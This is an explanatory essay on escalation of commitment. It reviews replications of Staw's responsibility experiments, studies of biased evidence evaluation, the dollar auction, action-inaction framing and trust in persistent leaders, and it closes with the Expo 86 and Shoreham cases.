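Preference could produce Staw's interaction only if its effect differed between good and bad results. It may well have a larger effect after bad results, because even people who once favoured the other division have good reason to support the funded one when it is thriving.

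The interaction is also compatible with prospect theory. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) describes the argument that people who made the first investment see the bad result as their own loss and therefore take more risks, while people who inherited the investment do not see the result as a loss.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the records office. Suppose a colleague wanted the new system as much as the manager did but had no say in the decision. The colleague should be as reluctant as the manager to give the system up if the reluctance comes from preference, but less reluctant if it comes from self-justification.

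### Attempts to repeat the result

Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition of Staw's experiment in which people had chosen a division that then did badly, and found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 participants gave that division an average of 46 per cent of the money, compared with 64.8 per cent in Staw's experiment.

Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and changed the subject from research funding to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. Some saw the later results labelled as yearly figures and others saw the same numbers labelled as quarterly, to test whether people persisted because they thought it was too early to judge.

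| Decision and participants | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's original: research funding | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, yearly, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, yearly, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarterly, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, yearly, New Zealand undergraduates | 49.8% | 50.4% |
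| Advertising, quarterly, New Zealand undergraduates | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, yearly, New Zealand undergraduates | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarterly, New Zealand undergraduates | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Across the seven new comparisons, the averages were 54 per cent after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones. This is strong evidence that the large gap in Staw's responsible group does not appear reliably. It is weaker evidence about responsibility itself, because nobody in these experiments had inherited someone else's choice. People who had might have withdrawn more money after bad results, which would mean that responsibility still made a difference.

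Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the full design with a Polish translation of Staw's case. They recruited 425 people and analysed 365 after removing those who finished suspiciously quickly or slowly. Responsibility had no detectable effect, either overall or in combination with bad results. Participants gave more to divisions that were doing well, whereas Staw's responsible students had given more to divisions that were doing badly.

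Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to explain their first choice in writing. Writing down reasons may strengthen commitment to a choice, but Armstrong and colleagues' participants did this and still gave no more after bad results than after good ones. Sample size is a more serious limitation, because the experiment, with 365 people in four groups, could easily have missed a moderate effect. If responsibility matters only after bad results, an experiment of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction only when the effect in the bad-result groups is nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

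Other results are more favourable to Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) ran a version of the experiment under the usual protocols of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the first investment and the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, partly supported Staw's conclusions about responsibility.

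Schultze and colleagues ran four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen. In the first, two groups chose a division and then split another €8 million without being asked to look for more information. They gave the chosen division 59 per cent of the money after bad results and 46 per cent after good ones, fairly close to Staw's result.

Another 176 students covered all four of Staw's conditions, but had to request extra information before dividing the money (and never received it).

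| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice | €3.74 million | €3.11 million |
| Inherited choice | €3.60 million | €4.08 million |

The interaction here was statistically significant and in the same direction as Staw's, but it isn't good evidence of self-justification, which would require a clear difference after bad results. In the bad-result groups, students who had made the earlier choice themselves gave only €0.14 million more than those who had inherited it. Most of the interaction came from the good-result groups, where people gave less to a successful division if they had chosen it themselves. (According to the paper's text, that group gave slightly more than the others, but the reported averages show the reverse.)

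The other three experiments included only bad results and gave students €20 million to allocate.

| Experiment | Students | Own choice | Inherited choice | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 204 | €10.0 million | €8.6 million | 0.3 |
| Third | 164 | €11.5 million | €8.7 million | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 204 | €10.1 million | €7.7 million | 0.6 |

Responsibility made a clear difference in all three studies, but none included groups whose earlier decision had turned out well, so a constant preference for one's own choice could also explain the difference. Students who had chosen the failing division themselves left about half of the new money in it, while those who had inherited the choice moved somewhat more of the money elsewhere. "Escalation" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the students who had made the earlier choice were mostly slower to withdraw.

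### How people judge evidence about their own decision

Schultze and colleagues wanted to know whether people responsible for a failed decision look for different evidence or judge the same evidence differently. Many researchers believed they look for different evidence, largely because of a 1987 study by Conlon and Parks with only 12 people in each condition. In that study, those responsible for the failure tended to ask for information about the past rather than the future, which Conlon and Parks interpreted as a search for support for the earlier decision.

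But the item these people requested most often was a report on why the company's research projects had succeeded or failed, which would help anyone trying to make a good decision. When Schultze and colleagues had people rate the items, the raters found this report more useful for deciding than the rest. They also rated information about the past as less useful for self-justification than information about the future.

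In the second experiment, the researchers gave students a more direct choice between favourable and unfavourable evidence. Students could read up to six of 12 expert reports, half of which recommended more funding for the failing division and half of which advised against it. To increase the pressure on students who had made the first choice, the researchers told them that their photograph and a description of their decisions would be shown at a scientific conference. Even so, students chose almost exactly as many unfavourable reports as favourable ones, whether or not they were responsible for the first choice. The researchers found no search bias in the third experiment either, which offered eight reports.

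The bias appeared in the third experiment, when students rated the reports they had read for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had no investment decision to make. Students who had inherited the earlier choice gave ratings similar to this group's, while those who had made it themselves leaned towards the favourable reports by an average of 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

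Schultze and colleagues attribute the contrast to people's wish to be, or at least appear, impartial. Picking three reports from each side is easy, but judging them evenly is harder, because a report that conflicts with one's opinion attracts more attention, and closer reading turns up more flaws. Kelly and Milkman describe committed people as seeking out supporting evidence and discounting the rest, but these experiments support only the discounting.

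The biased ratings seem to account for roughly a third of the effect of responsibility on funding. In the third experiment, the standardised coefficient linking responsibility to reinvestment fell from 0.31 to 0.21 once the analysis included the ratings. In the fourth, it fell from 0.26 to 0.16.

This could mean that biased judgement leads people to reinvest, or that people decide to reinvest and then rate the reports to match. The fourth experiment tried to distinguish these by giving everyone four reports and varying the quality of the arguments. Students allocated €9.8 million when the favourable reports were well argued and €7.5 million when they were poorly argued. Well-argued unfavourable reports reduced the allocation from €9.7 million to €7.7 million. So the students had not already made up their minds. But the researchers varied the reports rather than the bias, so a lingering preference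 for the division could still have influenced both the ratings and the funding.

The fourth experiment also complicates the idea that responsible people are the biased ones. People responsible for the earlier choice gave ratings close to the outsiders', while students who had inherited the choice leaned against further funding. The gap between these two groups was about the same as before, but which one looked biased depended on the baseline. Schultze and colleagues suggest that the shift may have occurred because the outsiders had rated the unfavourable reports slightly higher to begin with.

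For the records office, these findings imply that asking the manager to collect arguments for going back would not be enough. The manager might collect them fairly and still find them less convincing than a newcomer would.

### Responsibility with real money at stake

Staw's case has no correct answer, and nobody gains or loses money from the allocation. The three experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* avoided both problems by using a simplified poker game against a computer, with bonuses that depended on the score.

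In the second experiment, 49 people each played 150 hands. They could see both players' cards and three of the five shared cards. A first payment of 50 of the 150 points revealed the fourth shared card. The player could then quit with the remaining 100 points or pay them to reveal the last card and receive 300 points for a win or nothing for a loss. If p is the probability of losing, continuing is worth 300 × (1 − p) points on average (ignoring rare ties), so it beats quitting when p is below two-thirds.

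In a third of the hands, the player decided whether to make the first payment. In the others, a computer adviser decided, either at random or by paying only when the player was more likely to win or tie than to lose. Players knew which adviser was deciding. Before the game, they had looked at every opening hand and said whether they would pay to continue with it, which measured their initial preferences.

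Players were more likely to continue if they had made the first payment themselves, at the same probability of losing and after accounting for initial preference. This held even compared with the adviser that chose well, so distrust of random decisions can't fully explain it.

A third experiment, with 80 people online, also varied the wording. Half of the players started with nothing and gained points, and half started with 27,000 points and lost them, although the payoffs were identical. The table converts the reported odds ratios into the chance of continuing for a player who would otherwise continue half the time.

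| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance of continuing, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Player made the first payment (compared with random adviser) | 2.7 | 73% |
| Player initially favoured the hand | 2.1 | 68% |
| Outcomes described as losses (compared with gains) | 1.7 | 63% |
| Good adviser made the first payment (compared with random adviser) | 1.5 | 59% |

The analysis allowed some of these factors to affect one another, so the ratios rank them only roughly. The result for loss wording was barely statistically significant.

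Preference and responsibility both seem to matter here, contrary to the 2009 finding that preference explains everything. But preference was measured by a single yes-or-no answer, so people who strongly liked a hand and people who barely liked it both answered yes. Those who strongly liked it were presumably more likely to pay in the real game and then to continue. Players also had to judge the odds themselves, so someone who overestimated a hand at the first payment might do so again at the second. This selection problem, which also affects the experiments on mental effort, probably inflates the apparent effect of responsibility.

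The loss wording narrowed the gap between players' willingness to continue after their own decisions and after an adviser's, mainly because they became more willing to continue after an adviser's payment. This fits the prospect theory explanation that people responsible for a decision escalate because they already see the situation as a loss. The support is only slight, because the finding is statistically weak and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

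Responsibility also had a benefit. Players often abandoned hands that were worth continuing, and did so more often when an adviser had made the first payment. A person who isn't responsible for an earlier decision can therefore make the opposite mistake and give up too soon.

Not every experiment with real money has found an effect of responsibility. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found none in 2020, and their participants were less likely to continue after larger investments. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* suggests this was because those participants knew neither the cost of the first investment nor its chance of success when they made it. They may have felt little need to defend a decision that was close to a guess.

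### How strong the effect looks now

In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of the many proposed causes of escalation. They found that initial preference had a small positive effect on escalation, which they considered too weak to fully explain the effect of responsibility. They also found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants made the first decision themselves and studies that assigned it to them.

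Neither explanation fits that second result well. Telling people they made a decision should not make them prefer it, nor should it threaten their self-image as much as a real mistake would. Participants in hypothetical cases may be acting out how they think a responsible executive would behave, which would make these studies a poor guide to real decisions.

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad consequences both contribute to escalation, but that escalation can occur without them.

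Responsibility for an earlier decision probably makes people slower to withdraw, by perhaps a third of a standard deviation in a typical laboratory experiment. With an effect of that size, the average person who made the earlier decision would be slower to withdraw than about 63 per cent of people who inherited it. This rough estimate gives some weight to the failed replications, because the effects of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations all come from one research group.

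The effect could be larger outside the laboratory, because these experiments create only a small difference in responsibility. In the Göttingen studies, students who inherited the first decision still rated their responsibility for the division's future at 6.0 to 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.2 to 8.5 for those who made it. A student who has spent 15 minutes on a fictitious company also has much less to defend than a manager who persuaded a whole office to change systems.

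## What happens when the decision is repeated

The records office pays for its migration one month at a time, so a manager who approves the third step will face the same decision a month later. In most escalation experiments, people decide only once after bad news.

Each approval adds another $20,000 to the sunk cost. It also makes the person who gives it responsible for that spending, so even a successor who approved month three would then have a decision of their own to defend. Both effects should strengthen commitment, while repeated bad news should weaken it.

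How fast it should weaken depends on what the manager believed at the start. Suppose the office had finished the migration, but searches were so slow that the new system saved nothing. Each month the contractor offers to try a repair for $20,000. A working system would save $150,000, so an attempt is worth paying for if its chance of success is above about 13 per cent. The manager thinks there is an even chance that the system can be repaired at all. If it can, each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of working.

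| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the system is repairable | Chance that the next attempt works | Average value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | $30,000 |
| 1 | 38% | 15% | $22,500 |
| 2 | 26% | 11% | $15,900 |
| 3 | 18% | 7% | $10,700 |

The manager should stop after two failures. But a manager who sticks to the original estimate of 20 per cent will think every attempt is worth buying, however many have failed. This manager escalates without giving any weight to sunk costs, by treating each month's decision as if it were the first.

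### Four chances to abandon a failing project

*The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) turned Arkes and Blumer's radar plane scenario into a series of decisions. The researchers asked 110 American undergraduates to play a company vice president and put between $5 million and $10 million into the project. The students then learned that the project was unfinished and needed more money. They could abandon it or invest an amount from a new range, and those who continued faced the same choice again, up to four times in all.

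In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of continuing was about 98 per cent at the first opportunity to stop and 68 per cent at the fourth. Jackson and colleagues conclude that 68 per cent of participants never abandoned the project, but they seem to have misread the model. Students who quit made no further choices, so the 68 per cent should apply only to those who reached the fourth choice. Multiplying the model's predictions for all four choices gives just over 50 per cent.

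Other numbers in the paper support the lower figure. The analyses that include decisions to abandon the project appear to cover 53 more observations than those limited to decisions to invest. This suggests that 53 of the 110 students quit and 57 (52 per cent) never did. That also fits the paper's closing statement that "over half" continued to the end.

The students who continued gave less and less beyond the minimum.

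| Decision | Amount they could choose | Average amount, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | $5–10 million | $6.3 million |
| First chance to stop | $3–6 million | $3.45 million |
| Second | $2–5 million | $2.24 million |
| Third | $4–7 million | $4.12 million |
| Fourth | $1–4 million | $1.06 million |

Jackson and colleagues see some good news for organisations in the finding that people waste proportionally less as a project goes on, but the saving is small. After the initial investment, students who never stopped had to put in at least another $10 million, and the averages in the table add up to $10.9 million. Most of the cost of continuing came from the minimum payments, which students could avoid only by quitting.

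Students also became less confident in their decisions, by about a quarter of a point each time on a seven-point scale, and angrier, by about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale. Anger did not predict whether they would continue at the next choice. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 30 per cent higher odds of continuing, but this result was barely statistically significant. It also doesn't show that losing confidence makes people stop, since students who thought the project had better prospects would probably have been both more confident and more willing to continue.

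The choices were hypothetical and didn't affect what the students earned. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may take more risks with a company's money than with their own, which would make the students too persistent. Real managers spend a company's money too, but they have jobs and reputations at stake, which could make them more or less persistent. The experiment had no comparison group that received neutral or good news, so it can't separate the effect of repeated failure from the effect of being asked again.

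Earlier experiments produced conflicting results about what happens after the first escalation. Jackson and colleagues describe a 1977 study by Staw and Fox in which people invested heavily just after the first bad result, cut back at the next decision, and then invested significantly more at the one after that. In McCain's 1986 study, which had ten decisions, people escalated at the first decision after failure and then withdrew.

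The options available to participants may explain some of the difference. Staw and Fox let people invest nothing, but the project continued, so someone who had cut back could easily change their mind. McCain allowed participants to quit after the third decision. Staw and Fox's three decisions are also too few to establish a pattern of falling and rising investment, and McCain's longer series gives better evidence that commitment eventually declines.

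Jackson and colleagues mention that this decline may occur because people learn to give up a strategy that keeps getting punished. The project in their experiment never had a good month, but real projects often do. An occasional success might keep people going for much longer, though the experiment didn't test this.

### How small bids add up in the dollar auction

The game theorist Martin Shubik described a simple example of repeated commitment in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions* credits Shubik with showing that both bidders end up paying well over a dollar.

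Suppose two people take turns bidding, each going 10 cents above the other. The table shows the trailing bidder's position at several points. The last column assumes that this bidder raises once more, gets outbid and then gives up.

| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of stopping now | Result of raising if the rival stops | Result of raising if the rival bids again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.20 | −$0.10 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
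| $0.50 | $0.60 | −$0.50 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| $0.80 | $0.90 | −$0.80 | $0.00 | −$1.00 |
| $0.90 | $1.00 | −$0.90 | −$0.10 | −$1.10 |
| $1.90 | $2.00 | −$1.90 | −$1.10 | −$2.10 |

When the bids reach 50 and 60 cents, the two bidders have together committed more than the dollar is worth. Once one of them bids a dollar, neither can make a profit. Yet at every step, raising leaves the bidder 80 cents better off than stopping if the rival gives up, and 20 cents worse off if the rival bids again.

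Let q be the chance that the rival will stop after the next bid. Raising costs another 20 cents and wins a dollar with probability q, so it is worthwhile if q is above 20 per cent. The amount already bid cancels out, as the sunk cost S did for the records office. So the economists' rule sets no fixed figure, such as a dollar, at which a bidder should stop. A bidder at $1.90 who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will stop after the next bid should raise.

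The mistake, if there is one, is in the estimate of q. A rival who has answered 15 bids in a row probably does not stop 30 per cent of the time. It can also be a mistake to enter the auction without considering that the other person will reason the same way.

If each bidder had a 20 per cent chance of stopping at each turn, just enough for the other's raises to break even, about one auction in nine would go past a dollar. The proportion is much higher in experiments. In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike auctioned 10 Swiss francs to groups of four students, who stood to lose real money. The highest bid passed 10 francs in six of the seven groups, and the winners lost an average of 4.64 francs.

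In another seven groups, only the winner had to pay, and just two people bid above 10 francs, by half a franc at most. The difference was statistically significant, though the groups were few, and it suggests that having to pay for a losing bid, not just the enjoyment of winning, keeps people in the auction.

Hafenbrädl and Woike tested the common objection that the auction is a trick that works only because people don't see what is coming. They ran it online with a prize of 50 cents and a computer opponent. Beforehand, they asked some participants to imagine having bid 48 cents and being outbid at 50, and to say what they would do. This made no noticeable difference to how high they later bid. Those who weren't asked bid an average of 65 cents, even though they knew they were playing against a computer.

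Hafenbrädl and Woike think that competition under time pressure puts people into an excited state that they can't anticipate, in which they focus on beating the other bidder rather than on what winning costs. The online participants who bid more reported stronger positive feelings, such as excitement, but they reported them after the auction, so this is weak support. In *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980), the psychologist Allan Teger uses the dollar auction to examine international conflicts, labour disputes and price wars, in which each side also has an opponent to beat.

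The most famous result is also one of the least reliable. In a class of about 70 executive MBA students, J. Keith Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill for $2,000. The students had just seen another $20 bill sell for $54. But Murnighan raised the minimum bid increment to as much as $50, and the winner didn't have to pay the full amount. Some students may have suspected this and not taken the bidding seriously.

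People seem to learn from going through the whole auction. When Hafenbrädl and Woike's students played again, the highest bid passed 10 francs in only one of the seven groups. Executives with at least seven years of professional experience also bid less the second time, although they still overbid in three of seven groups, down from four. Experience also helped people in a similar game with different rules. A manager is much less likely to get a second attempt at the same migration. Repeated approvals within one project don't provide this kind of experience, because the manager sees the final bill only at the end.

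A sunk-cost effect could add to the escalation, but high bids alone don't prove that there is one, because the 20 per cent threshold stays the same throughout. If there is one, people should become more willing to bid as they spend more. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* derives this prediction for online auctions in which bidders pay for every bid.

### Whether continuing or stopping requires an action

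Many projects continue until somebody stops them, unlike a dollar auction, which ends unless somebody bids. If the office's contract renewed automatically every month, the manager could continue by doing nothing.

Status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an existing option, is one reason to expect repeated decisions to favour continuing. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios from the 1988 paper that first demonstrated the bias experimentally. They found strong support for it in three, on budget allocation, investments and college jobs, but not in the fourth, on car colour.

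Researchers have also studied continuation with tasks in which people pay as they go. In *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980) had people pay for each tick of a counter, hoping it would reach a number that won them cash. They could quit at any time. In a related 1979 experiment, Brockner, Shaw and Rubin found that people who had to act to stop put in more money than those who had to act to continue.

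In four experiments, Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found that people were more willing to continue a project when it would end unless they acted. This counts against making every project stop unless someone renews it, which the evidence above seems to support. The experiments also used the radar plane scenario, with half of the $10 million budget spent when a competitor launches a better product. Some participants read that the project would end unless they acted to authorise more money, and others read that it would continue unless they acted to stop it. Everyone rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100.

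| Participants | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | 40 | 0.62 |
| 166 Americans online | 54 | 45 | 0.27 |
| 198 Americans online | 50 | 39 | 0.31 |
| 152 students in Hong Kong, first answer | 54 | 47 | 0.27 |
| The same students, after imagining how they would feel about success or failure | 54 | 44 | 0.41 |

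The combined difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53. The average person who had to act to continue was therefore more willing to continue than about 64 per cent of those who had to act to stop.

Feldman and Wong attribute this to a feeling that some action is needed after bad results. They cite an earlier study in which two football coaches lose a match, one after changing the team and the other after leaving it alone. When people knew nothing about previous matches, 78 per cent thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When they were told that both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31 per cent thought so. Doing nothing is harder to defend after a failure, and someone who has to authorise a budget can feel that doing so is a response to the problem.

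The large effect in the first experiment probably has another cause as well. People who had to act to continue were authorising only the next year's budget, while people who did nothing let the whole project proceed as planned. One more year is a smaller commitment, so it should be easier to accept. The second experiment removed this difference by having people authorise the rest of the project, and the effect fell to 0.27. The participants had changed too, but the effect was also 0.27 in the first answers of the later Hong Kong students, who read wording similar to the second experiment's. So 0.27 is probably a better estimate than 0.37 of the call to action's effect alone. Approving a project one month at a time may increase that effect, because each commitment is small.

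All four experiments used the same hypothetical scenario, and Feldman and Wong caution against strong conclusions until researchers have tried others. Their results are also compatible with those of Brockner, Shaw and Rubin. Feldman and Wong's participants all had to consider the project, whichever option required action. Outside a laboratory, a project that continues by default may get no consideration at all. Requiring the manager to renew the contract each month gives them a chance to think about it, but may also make signing feel like doing something about the slow searches. If the requests are very frequent, the manager may not even think about them.

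### Why small steps mostly delay an exit

Small approvals might also lead to larger ones through the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, demonstrated the effect in two experiments, including one in which different people made the two requests. However, *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine, notes that average effects in meta-analyses tend to be small and that nobody has since obtained one as large as the original. It reports that the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003.

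The effect may well be real, but it looks too small and unreliable to explain much escalation. The experiments also tested new requests, not requests for more money after a failure. At most, they suggest that approving a cheap pilot made it slightly easier for the manager to approve the full migration.

The evidence that repeated bad news weakens commitment is somewhat better. The students who never quit in Jackson and colleagues' experiment had run out of decisions, and they might have stopped if the project had kept failing. If they had quit at the rate seen at the fourth choice, fewer than half of them would have continued through two more. McCain's participants also eventually withdrew, and even the bidding for Murnighan's $20 bill stopped. None of these experiments compared a project approved in steps with one approved all at once, so they can't show that the steps delay stopping. Dividing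 a project into steps also creates chances to stop that a single approval would not.

But a delay can make an exit useless. The records office has only three steps left, and the manager's commitment may not fade that quickly. If the manager hesitates for a month and pays for one more step, going back will no longer be the better choice.

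## How organisations keep failing projects going

Other people also influence the office manager's decision. A board approved the migration, the contractor expects three more payments, and some staff may have taken jobs to run the new system. Their expectations can make a hesitant manager more reluctant to stop, and can keep the project going even if the manager decides it should end.

### Trust in people who persist

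A manager who reverses course might lose some of the board's trust. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested whether people trust someone more for persisting with a failing project. They recruited 3,888 Americans for three experiments and analysed data from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, a chief executive has completed 90 per cent of a product's development when a competitor launches a better one. Some participants read that the executive paid to finish the product, and others that the executive cut the company's losses. Both groups then rated the executive.

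| Quality | Executive who finished | Executive who stopped | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.10 | 3.77 | 0.41 |
| Benevolence | 3.65 | 3.35 | 0.40 |
| Ability | 4.13 | 3.97 | 0.18 |
| Sense of humour | 2.97 | 2.76 | 0.29 |

The difference in ability may be due to chance, but participants clearly didn't think less of an executive's competence for finishing an inferior product. The result for humour is odd because nothing in the story suggests that persistent executives are funnier. Participants may have rated them higher partly just because they liked them more.

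In the second experiment, each of 602 people could send any share of a small real-money bonus to someone who had supposedly made the chief executive's choice. The researchers said they would triple whatever was sent, and that the recipient could then return some of it. Participants sent an average of 60 per cent of their bonus to people who had persisted and 47 per cent to people who had stopped. Based on the unrounded averages, they sent 29 per cent more to those who had persisted.

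In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the executive's choice themselves and then decided how much of the tripled money to return. Those who persisted returned 35 per cent on average, and those who stopped returned 31 per cent. At those rates, a dollar sent to someone who persisted would bring back about $1.05, compared with $0.93 from someone who stopped. Participants were right to trust the persistent people more, though the difference was small.

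Some participants in the third experiment knew that the sender would see their choice, but they were no more likely to persist than the rest. This counts against the idea that participants persisted as a calculated way to win trust. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even when no one is watching.

None of the people judging the executive owned shares in the company. A board that has to pay for the rest of the migration may be less impressed by a manager who carries on. But colleagues, voters and future employers often bear little of the cost. If they admire persistence, carrying on can benefit the manager while harming the project.

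### When the manager knows more than the board

Economists call it an agency problem when someone acting for others has different interests and better information than they do. In 1989 the accounting researchers Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut proposed an explanation of the sunk-cost effect based on reputation and unequal information. In explanations of this kind, a manager may continue a bad project to hide that they chose badly.

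Suppose only the manager knows that the estimated savings have fallen to $30,000. Going back would reveal the failure, and the manager expects this to cost them $15,000 in future pay. They think the board has a 40 per cent chance of finding out anyway if they go on, so the expected cost of going on is $6,000. Going on therefore saves the manager an expected $9,000, although it leaves the office $20,000 worse off.

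A bonus that depended on the project's results would make the manager bear some of the office's loss. The manager would still gain by continuing if (1 − d)R > sL, where R is the cost to the manager's reputation, d is the chance of discovery if the project continues, L is the office's loss from continuing, and s is the manager's share of that loss. Here, stopping would be better for the manager only if they bore more than 45 per cent of the loss.

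Managers can have an incentive to continue failing projects even if the board suspects that they do so. Suppose half of all managers are good at choosing systems, and 20 per cent of their projects fail, compared with 60 per cent of other managers' projects. If a manager stops a project and reveals that it failed, the board should put the chance that the manager is good at 25 per cent. If all managers continue even when their projects are failing, the board learns nothing from a decision to continue, and its estimate stays at 50 per cent. A manager with a failing project therefore looks better by continuing, even though the board knows that everyone does.

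The manager in this example isn't biased. They have an accurate estimate, give no weight to the $40,000 already spent, and would go back at once if they owned the office. Someone driven by self-justification might continue even with their own money and nobody watching. The agency account therefore predicts that managers will stop sooner if the board sees the same figures as they do, or if they are penalised less for admitting a failure.

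Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, emphasise explanations in which neither firms nor their employees behave irrationally. These can't account for all of the laboratory results, because the poker players who were more likely to continue after making the first payment themselves had no employer to hide a mistake from. But a manager in an organisation can have both the motive to hide a mistake and whatever motive the poker players had, and an outsider who sees only the decision to continue can't tell them apart.

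### Expo 86

In *Expo 86* (1986), the management scholars Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied how such pressures built up over several years as the government of British Columbia pursued a world's fair in Vancouver. They proposed that escalation begins with a project's apparent prospects and the psychology of the people in charge, but can later depend more on the institutions around the project.

The forecasts for Expo 86 grew much worse over time. In British Columbia's *Debates of the Legislative Assembly* (1984), an opposition politician cited an earlier budget. The *Pacific Tribune* (1984), a left-wing newspaper, reported a study by economists at the University of British Columbia. The Los Angeles Times' *Expo '86* (1986) gave estimates two weeks after the fair closed.

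| Date | Estimated total cost | Estimated loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | – | $6 million | *Expo 86* |
| April 1982 | $283 million | – | Legislative Assembly of British Columbia |
| October 1984 | Over $806 million | $558 million | *Pacific Tribune* |
| 1985 | – | Over $300 million | *Expo 86* |
| After the fair, 1986 | $1.2 billion | About $230 million | Los Angeles Times |

The economists' figure of $558 million is not directly comparable with the other losses, because it includes policing, road improvements and what the province could have earned from the land.

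The government came closest to cancelling the fair in the spring of 1984. Construction unions wanted all the building work, while Premier Bill Bennett wanted to let non-union firms compete for it. *Remembering EXPO 86* (2026), by ICBA, an association of contractors who benefited from Bennett's policy, dates his televised address on the dispute to 29 March. He gave Jimmy Pattison, the businessman in charge of the fair, ten days to reach a deal with the unions and then recommend whether to cancel.

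On 4 April, opposition members asked in the legislature whether costs had risen above $700 million. The tourism minister replied that the current budget was not yet public. Bennett said Pattison's report would deal with labour relations, because the fair's directors already had instructions to make it economically feasible. So when the government formally considered stopping, it examined the risk that strikes would disrupt the fair but did not review whether the fair was still worth its cost.

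Pattison advised Bennett to stop because the risk of disruption was too great, according to KnowBC's *Expo 86 and a New Premier*. Bennett went ahead anyway. In May his government gave itself the power to override union rules on projects like Expo, and in August it used that power to divide the site into union and non-union zones. The fair opened on time in May 1986. Bennett had reduced the risk that worried Pattison, so he had not simply ignored bad news. The threat of cancellation had also put public pressure on the unions, so it may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

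By then, many people had something to gain from the fair. Vancouver's mayor, Mike Harcourt, had been a critic, but the Los Angeles Times reported that he gave his support in return for millions of dollars in city improvements. Companies that Pattison owned won contracts for neon signs and the official guide. The unions and their non-union rivals, who were fighting over who would build the fair, would both have lost work if Bennett had cancelled it. This left fewer influential people with a reason to argue for stopping, although it doesn't prove that these groups kept Expo going.

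In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues defend the decision to continue. Bennett told them in an interview that the fair was meant to attract international attention, tourism and trade, and to leave useful infrastructure. A government could reasonably accept a loss on the fair in return for those benefits. Bennett had already promised a "lasting legacy" in 1980, which suggests he didn't add that reason in hindsight.

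The economists had doubted these benefits in 1984. They argued that the same money would create more jobs in reforestation, and that a fair would not persuade companies to invest in the province. They also pointed out that every world's fair in North America since 1962, except Seattle's, had lost money. But they underestimated attendance: they assumed 14.6 million visits, and more than 22 million people paid to enter.

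Radzicki and colleagues also built a computer model of a project that continues for all 48 months, although its expected total cost exceeds its expected benefits after month 17. They present this as escalation without error by the manager. In their equations, the money already spent counts towards both the cost of stopping and the cost of finishing, so it cancels out, as the economists' rule requires. But the simulated manager keeps giving weight to the original, optimistic estimates as bad results come in. Whether that is an error depends on how reliable those estimates were.

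Expo is therefore a less clear example of escalation than its growing losses suggest. The published estimates cover the whole fair, but the decision in April 1984 should have depended on comparing the remaining costs with what the province would still gain. The evidence that the government avoided making this comparison in public is stronger than the evidence that the comparison would have favoured cancellation.

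Later praise for the fair does not settle the matter either, because the fair's $1.2 billion figure is more than four times the 1982 estimate. ICBA says the projects built for Expo finished "on time and under budget", and BCBusiness' *1980s* calls the fair a model of financial success. A project can finish within its budget if the people in charge keep raising the budget, and each increase also makes the earlier warnings easier to forget.

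### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York, is a clearer case of an organisation continuing a project for too long, though its owner eventually gave it up. Ross and Staw (1993) used it in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* to study how escalation ends. When the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the project in 1966, it expected the plant to cost $75 million. By 1989 the cost had risen to more than $5 billion.

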